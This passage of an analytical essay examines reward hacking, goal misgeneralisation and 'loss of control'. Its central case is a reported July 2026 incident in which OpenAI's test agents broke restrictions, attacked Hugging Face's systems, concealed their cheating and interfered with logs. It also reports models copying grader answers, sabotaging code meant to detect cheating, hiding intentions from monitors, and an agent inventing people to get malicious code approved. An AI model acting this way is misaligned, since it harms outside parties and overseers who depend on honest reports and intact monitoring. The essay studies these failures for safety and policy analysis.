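In one case, it isn't even obvious what the right behaviour would have been. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The researchers might have wanted it to find lines or to find yellow things, and the training didn't distinguish between those goals.

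Something like this happens outside games too. Rogero describes a model that was supposed to find pneumonia in chest scans but instead identified scans from hospitals with higher rates of pneumonia. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but it is closer to CoinRun under Langosco and colleagues' distinction, because the model failed at its task once the hospitals changed.

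The CoinRun agent did what people wanted in training and something else afterwards. People noticed because somebody thought of moving the coin; they could not have noticed from the agent's excellent training score. Once they knew, correcting it was easy. Control failed in the learned behaviour, and the hardest part for developers of a larger system would be to think of all the changes they ought to test. Langosco and colleagues add that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its abilities to do much worse.

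### How often current models cheat

People usually call specification gaming in language models "reward hacking," or simply "cheating." *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example. An agent had to search a large log file for entries that met certain conditions, which would take about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked around the folder, found a file containing the grader's answers, and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly.

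Whether o3 produced the wanted result depends on what the person in charge wanted. The list was correct, so it was enough for someone who needed the list, but it didn't help someone who wanted to find out whether o3 could make one.

Thaman tested 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on tasks that offered shortcuts of this kind. The rate of cheating ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training as R1-Zero, cheated in only 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero's much more extensive reinforcement learning may well explain the difference, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

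Other studies report much higher rates. According to Rogero, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working it out.

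Averaging these figures would be a mistake because Thaman's percentages are shares of all runs, whereas Cursor's is a share of the successes. An early version of a benchmark may also have more loopholes than a finished one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers state what they are counting, what opportunities the model had to cheat, and whether it still cheats after they close the loophole.

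The length of a test also affects how much cheating it finds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it. Two of the five models never cheated. The other three often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of discovering a shortcut in each game and always uses it from then on. It would cheat in 10% of single-game tests. In runs of ten games, it would cheat in 41% of games on average, and 65% of runs would include some cheating. Short tests can therefore understate how often an agent that works for hours will cheat.

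It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, two studies found that they generally do, though OpenAI's models were an exception in one and Anthropic's in the other, while a third study found the opposite. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time, but could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks. Thaman's results support that possibility, since models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants.

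Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated 80% of the time both with the original instructions and when researchers added "Please do not cheat." When they asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, it cheated 95% of the time. Closing the loopholes works better. In Thaman's tests, simple changes that closed them reduced the rate of cheating by 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and the models completed just as many tasks.

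### Can people notice the cheating?

If developers miss the cheating, they may badly misjudge what a model can do, as METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

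So far, much of the cheating has been easy to spot. In 72% of the cases that Thaman found, the model had written down a reason for what it was doing, often treating it as an ordinary way to solve the problem. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have become better at hiding them.

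Rogero cites OpenAI research in which penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning led it to hide its intentions while it went on cheating. Developers who want to notice cheating therefore have a reason not to punish every sign of it. Bengio and colleagues report that models exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

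Cheating also occurs outside tests. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce reviewed transcripts of people using coding agents and found many cases where the agent exaggerated its success or weakened a check on its work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case. A user who accepts such work may not learn for months, if ever, that it is faulty.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

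In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of how learning to cheat affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They started with a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks where they knew these tricks would work.

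The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. According to Rogero's summary, deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research all became much more common. When the researchers asked the model to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

This resembles what happened to Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model, but they had prepared the examples of bad behaviour. In the Anthropic study, the model came up with its own ways to cheat during training and was rewarded for using them. The documents helped it do this, so the study doesn't show how often it would happen without that help.

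Further training with human feedback, the usual remedy, made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved in more complex tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

Three other remedies did better: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in the safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not develop. One explanation is that a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so it doesn't learn to be the kind of character that ignores them. Rogero notes that researchers don't really understand why the method works, that later work has found gaps in it, and that its inventors recommend it only alongside other safeguards.

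By the third test this is fairly good news, because the researchers could prevent most of the wider harm even where they couldn't prevent the cheating. But they already knew that their coding tasks had loopholes, and a company that doesn't know this about its own tasks has no particular reason to use the remedy.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a security benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the benchmark.

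This was not what OpenAI wanted, and it didn't improve the agents' scores, whereas policy C at least has a high score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the agents had already cheated to get the answers they needed. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found the answers.

The behaviour probably came from training. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, because the run had reinforced them. It thinks this may have made the model more inclined to try similar things later. If so, the model learned to cheat where cheating was rewarded and kept doing it where it wasn't, somewhat like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

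The tasks made matters worse because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898, and the agents rarely gave up. VandeHei and Allen quote one agent that recognised the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some other agents refused to take part.

OpenAI could have noticed sooner. A team had seen agents breaking their restrictions in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how significant it was. The company also had a system for monitoring what its models write as they reason, but an employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) said that models undergoing evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the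 agents broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

The answer to the third test changed over time. In early July, staff removed the access the agents had gained and restarted the tests without understanding what had caused the problem. Within days, the agents had found other ways round the restrictions. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, locked away the model and delayed its most advanced training. There is no sign that the agents could have prevented this. But they had already obtained private data from another company, and stopping them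 couldn't undo that.

Control failed at several levels. Training had encouraged cheating, and the agents made plans that nobody had approved. The safeguards were also weaker than those on OpenAI's products. The company later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack its infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment had never been truly sealed off. OpenAI also failed to act on its own early warnings.

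OpenAI at first regarded the incident mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it now understands the attack as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Both descriptions seem right, since better security could have contained the agents and better training might have made them less likely to attempt the attack. Nobody foresaw the attack partly because the agents found their own solution, but it went on for so long largely because of decisions about what to monitor and whom to tell.

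Agents had misbehaved in similar ways before the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to hide what they had done. OpenAI calls the attack the most severe such activity by its models that it has identified.

### Five cases compared

The answers below are from the point of view of the people who ran each system. Hugging Face would answer differently for the 2026 incident, because it had no say in the test and could not switch off the agents.

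| Case | Was the result wanted? | Could people notice a problem? | Could they correct or stop it? | Where did control fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition network | Yes | Yes, by checking its sums | Yes | It didn't |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Yes | Not reliably at the time, but the result of the game would show it | They could stop the program, but not take back the move | It didn't |
| Boat-racing agent | No | Yes, by watching it | Yes, by changing the reward | The objective |
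| CoinRun agent | In training, but not after the coin moved | Only by testing it with the coin elsewhere | Yes, by varying the coin's position in training | The learned behaviour |
| July 2026 incident | No | Yes, but they missed early signs and had not switched on the monitoring | Yes, but only after the harm to Hugging Face | The learned behaviour, the agents' plans, the safeguards and the organisation |

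## Is "loss of control" an accurate description or a rhetorical stretch?

In July 2026 *The New York Times* ran the headline "OpenAI Says its A.I. Models Went Rogue and Attacked a Digital Library", which the privacy group EPIC (2026) cited in comments to the Federal Trade Commission. In September the attack on Hugging Face was the main example at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing *Rogue AI* (2026). By then several writers had objected that software can't go rogue, and some were suspicious of "loss of control" too. They mostly accept that OpenAI's agents did something OpenAI didn't want and that the company was slow to stop it, so the dispute is about what the words add to those facts.

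### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that an AI system is out of control may mean any of these things:

- Nobody wrote the solution that the system found.
- The system did something its makers did not want.
- Nobody can stop the system.

Each can be true without the others. Nobody wrote the modular addition network's procedure, but the network added correctly. A hand-written program with a bug does something its author didn't want. A computer worm may be impossible to stop while doing exactly what its author intended. In the July attack, the agents worked out their own plan and OpenAI didn't want the result, but OpenAI eventually stopped them.

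Writers on both sides shift from one claim about control to another. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), an article in *The Nation*, begins with OpenAI agents that "had escaped the company's control during a testing run", which is a fair description. A few paragraphs later, while reporting a researcher's warning about human extinction, Futrelle writes of "the technology's lurches into ungovernable chaos". OpenAI shut the test down, so it is poor evidence that the technology is ungovernable.

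*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as "a hypothetical state" in which the operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse unwanted results. Yet in the institute's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), one of the report's authors described loss of control in 2026 as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening". The author's examples included models that, in research settings, deceived evaluators or modified code to avoid shutdown. Those results are worrying, but the researchers could presumably still end their experiments, so the examples don't fit the report's definition.

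Sceptics tend to slide the other way, from denying that the agents were unstoppable or superhuman to making the incident sound ordinary. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by knowing that the password was a surname and a room number. The comparison shows that getting past a password needn't take superintelligence. But the child was a guest at the hotel, while the agents broke into another company's systems. (Navaroli does call the AI incidents safety failures.)

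Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That may be a good reason to hold the user of a tool responsible. But nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, even if a company can be responsible for something it didn't order.

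### A car doesn't want anything

The most common objection is that these words imply that software has a will. Navaroli quotes the Associated Press's warning to journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) makes a similar complaint about "hallucination", the usual word for a language model's false statements. The word suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has briefly stopped doing so, but a model produces true and false statements by the same process.

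"Rogue" is open to this objection because people mostly use it for those with a will of their own, such as elephants and police officers, though oceanographers do speak of rogue waves. "Loss of control" is easier to defend because it describes whoever had control. When a driver loses control of a car on an icy road, the phrase means that the driver could steer a moment ago and now can't. It doesn't imply that the car wanted to leave the road, and a company can likewise lose control of agents that want nothing. A driver who recovers from a skid after two seconds still lost control for two seconds, so OpenAI's eventual success in stopping the agents doesn't show that it had control all along.

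Sinha also objects to reporters' use of the phrase "sandbox breakouts". But security engineers have long used "sandbox escape" for ordinary attacks on web browsers, without assuming that the malicious code wants anything.

The comparison with a car is also weak, because a car doesn't look for a way round a barrier. *Techdirt* describes an incident during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to persuade one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent needn't have felt anything, but a security engineer who expected it to behave like a skidding car would have designed the wrong safeguards.

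Describing agents as having goals is therefore sometimes useful. Saying that an agent "was trying to get the code approved" helps readers predict that it will try something else if the maintainer refuses. Futrelle says that agents can't feel excitement and only act as if they did, so at least some of the alarm about these incidents doesn't depend on believing that software has feelings.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues, more ambitiously, that the idea of rogue AI contains a contradiction. People who fear rogue AI imagine a system with general intelligence that follows a harmless instruction so literally that it ruins everything else. A chess engine can be that literal because it never meets a situation outside the rules of chess. But according to Archer and Suhendra, general intelligence includes the ability to step back when things go wrong and ask whether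 the plan still makes sense, so a system that followed an absurd instruction to the end wouldn't be generally intelligent. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story they are in and can't recognize it as absurd. On this view, the attack on Hugging Face revealed a limit of AI's intelligence.

Even if this is right, it should not reassure Hugging Face much, because an agent that can't question a bad plan may be harder to control than one that can. The contradiction also depends on a demanding definition of general intelligence. A system could fall short of that definition and still be good enough at hacking and persuasion to do a lot of damage. Some of OpenAI's agents did refuse to join the attack, which at least looks like questioning the plan, although Archer and Suhendra could reply that a refusal is another way of continuing the story. They acknowledge the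 danger in their subtitle, "But they still pose risks."

### Would every trained model be out of control?

If "loss of control" meant only that nobody wrote the solution, it would also apply to Graham's spam filter and the school nurse's regression line. The objection is sound against that use of the phrase. It is weak against people who call the July attack a loss of control, because they are describing what the agents did, not just how OpenAI made them.

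What counts as "loss of control" depends on how much someone must be able to do to have control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from a research centre in Beijing, reports that Chinese writers have no established definition of the phrase and generally use it for anything short of control.

One way to avoid an all-or-nothing answer is to grade cases by severity and duration, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) do at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Their scale runs from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control. Grading seems sensible, since people already distinguish a skid from a crash, but newspapers are likely to leave out qualifiers such as "strict".

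Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term "AI" in the sentence "AI is out of control". Bender, a linguist, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues used it in a funding proposal for a summer workshop in 1956, partly to distance themselves from Wiener's cybernetics. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, recommend products and write text. Bender warns that discussions can become incoherent if people don't define the term.

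This is good advice here. We learn nothing from the July attack about a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, so the attack is not evidence that "AI" in general is out of control. But Bender also says that these systems are all separate and purpose-built, which is less convincing for language models, because the same model may both translate a letter and attack a test network. What researchers learn from one of its uses can be relevant to the others.

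### Who gets the blame?

In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the artist Eryk Salvaggio argues that the word "rogue" hides human decisions. OpenAI turned off the model's safeguards for the test, gave it tasks that no model had solved, and left it a route to the internet through the software that fetched code packages. According to Salvaggio, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the unsolved set. He describes this as "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash,'" although that phrase also compares the model to an animal with a will.

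Salvaggio also objects to the way people count agents. He describes the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages as one model run 1,200 times, rather than as 1,200 minds conspiring, though he notes that OpenAI was testing two models and that about 95% of the agents involved came from one of them. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake. This helps explain why the agents agreed, but it is still worrying because one bad tendency can appear in hundreds of places at once.

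He concedes that nobody told the model to hack Hugging Face, though he argues that engineers who build something like a pinball machine for words have to know how its levers interact. That is a fair standard for a company, but it assumes that somebody could have known. OpenAI had early warnings and could certainly have foreseen that a model trained to find security flaws might exploit one. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen hundreds of agents organising an attack on a particular company.

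The choice of noun affects who seems guilty. At the Senate hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the result would "read like a criminal indictment" that included the defendant's confession.

Salvaggio's objection is a good one against many of the headlines, but it is weaker against "loss of control". "The models went rogue" doesn't mention the company, while "OpenAI lost control of its models" makes the company the subject of the sentence. Nor does losing control remove blame, since we don't excuse a driver with bald tyres for losing control on ice. Even "rogue" needn't excuse an employer. People called Nick Leeson a rogue trader after his hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank in 1995, but the official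 inquiry still criticised the bank's managers for failing to supervise him.

### Security failure or alignment failure?

Another objection is that dramatic words make bad engineering sound like a new force of nature. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that most cybersecurity practitioners saw the incidents as a failure to take basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to hide their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan think each side is partly right.

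The paper uses the phrase "loss of control", even in its title, but puts "rogue" in quotation marks. It defines AI control as security for agents, including the measures that limit what an agent can do. A loss of control is therefore a failure of those measures, and such a failure can be brief and repairable. The paper rejects the argument that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic because it must lead to an endless list of dangers. It favors identifying particular dangers and defending against each. Hacking is an urgent one, because agents can do it by themselves.

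Like the security practitioners, they think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they disagree with anyone who thinks thirty-year-old methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want more research on control, better tools, and companies organised so that people use them, and they expect extra money to do more good on this work than on alignment research.

Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, described AI as a tool that people could keep control of without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They now admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI might improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

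The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already disputed the claim that control would be enough without alignment. Evidence from the July attack supports the phrase "loss of control" better than the word "rogue" does. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, METR president Chris Painter testified that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating and attempted to interfere with logs. People need accurate logs to notice a problem and correct it. "Loss of control" is therefore close to a literal description when a system interferes with the means of supervising it, regardless of who gave it the opportunity.

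The two sides also draw opposite lessons from how badly the agents hid. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that the misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's investigation, worries that later agents will cover their tracks better, so there may not be another warning this clear. Futrelle quotes Cotra as feeling that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how close the incident came to a takeover, not how probable a takeover is. No agreed scale exists for measuring that distance, so it is hard to know what evidence would change the figure to 30% or 70%.

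Kapoor and Narayanan's reassurance depends on how many incidents come to light. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many never do. According to *Techdirt*, OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did that its agents were using an old German wiki as a message board. There is also some evidence that AI systems' behavior may become easier to hide. A senator asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people couldn't clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen partly unreadable reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

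Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "our warning shots", which is reasonable if it means that they show what a more capable system might do. But a warning shot misses, whereas people had to recover from these incidents, and we can't infer from their recovery that they would recover from the next one.

### What turns on the wording in law

Ambiguity about what "loss of control" means can decide whether a company has to report an incident under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. The law counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It separately lists loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident", but only if it causes death or bodily injury (CounselStack's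 copy of the code).

Nobody has reported any injuries from the attack on Hugging Face, so it fell outside the part of the definition that requires injury, even though newspapers could call it a loss of control. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to evade its monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour are exempt. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption applies.

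A federal bill is much broader. In the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a "loss-of-control scenario" by itself counts as an "adverse AI incident", and that clause doesn't mention injury. The same event could therefore count under one text but not the other. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the July attack to the European Union's AI Office, and cites assessments that American state laws may be badly equipped for such events.

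In criminal law, the difficulty is proving intent. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant gained access intentionally and knew the facts that made it unauthorised. If an agent did the hacking and no employee asked for it, there may be nobody with the required intent. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, thought the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they might, but that no company could say so after three or four incidents.

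Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a civil suit against OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. If the company answered that it couldn't guarantee its agents' behaviour, it might give the court a reason to restrict how it runs them.

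For compensation, the important choice is between negligence and strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm even if they were careful. In *The Alignment Mistake*, Slee gives driving as an example of negligence and making explosives as an example of strict liability. A driver who skids on ice that no careful person would have noticed may owe nothing, but a maker of explosives must pay regardless. Slee complains that technology leaders want a new category, "alignment", for problems that could fit one of these two.

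A defendant who claims to have lost control despite taking every reasonable precaution therefore has a defence under negligence but not under strict liability. If that claim is true, it is also an argument for strict liability. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability where agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability would settle who pays in some of the cases that worried Matthias, without requiring a court to find anyone who could have predicted the machine's behaviour.

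The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, has drafted a model state law under which a developer could not defend itself by showing that its AI model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that it had intelligence or intentions. The draft excludes AI models built for a single well-defined task in a constrained setting, so it would not cover a spam filter merely because the filter had learned its own rules. Under such a law, journalists could still write that an agent went rogue, but that description would not help the company avoid liability.

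Congress had not settled the matter by December. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, was planning a bill to make companies liable for their agents' attacks. In early December, Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported that House Democrats wanted new security rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.
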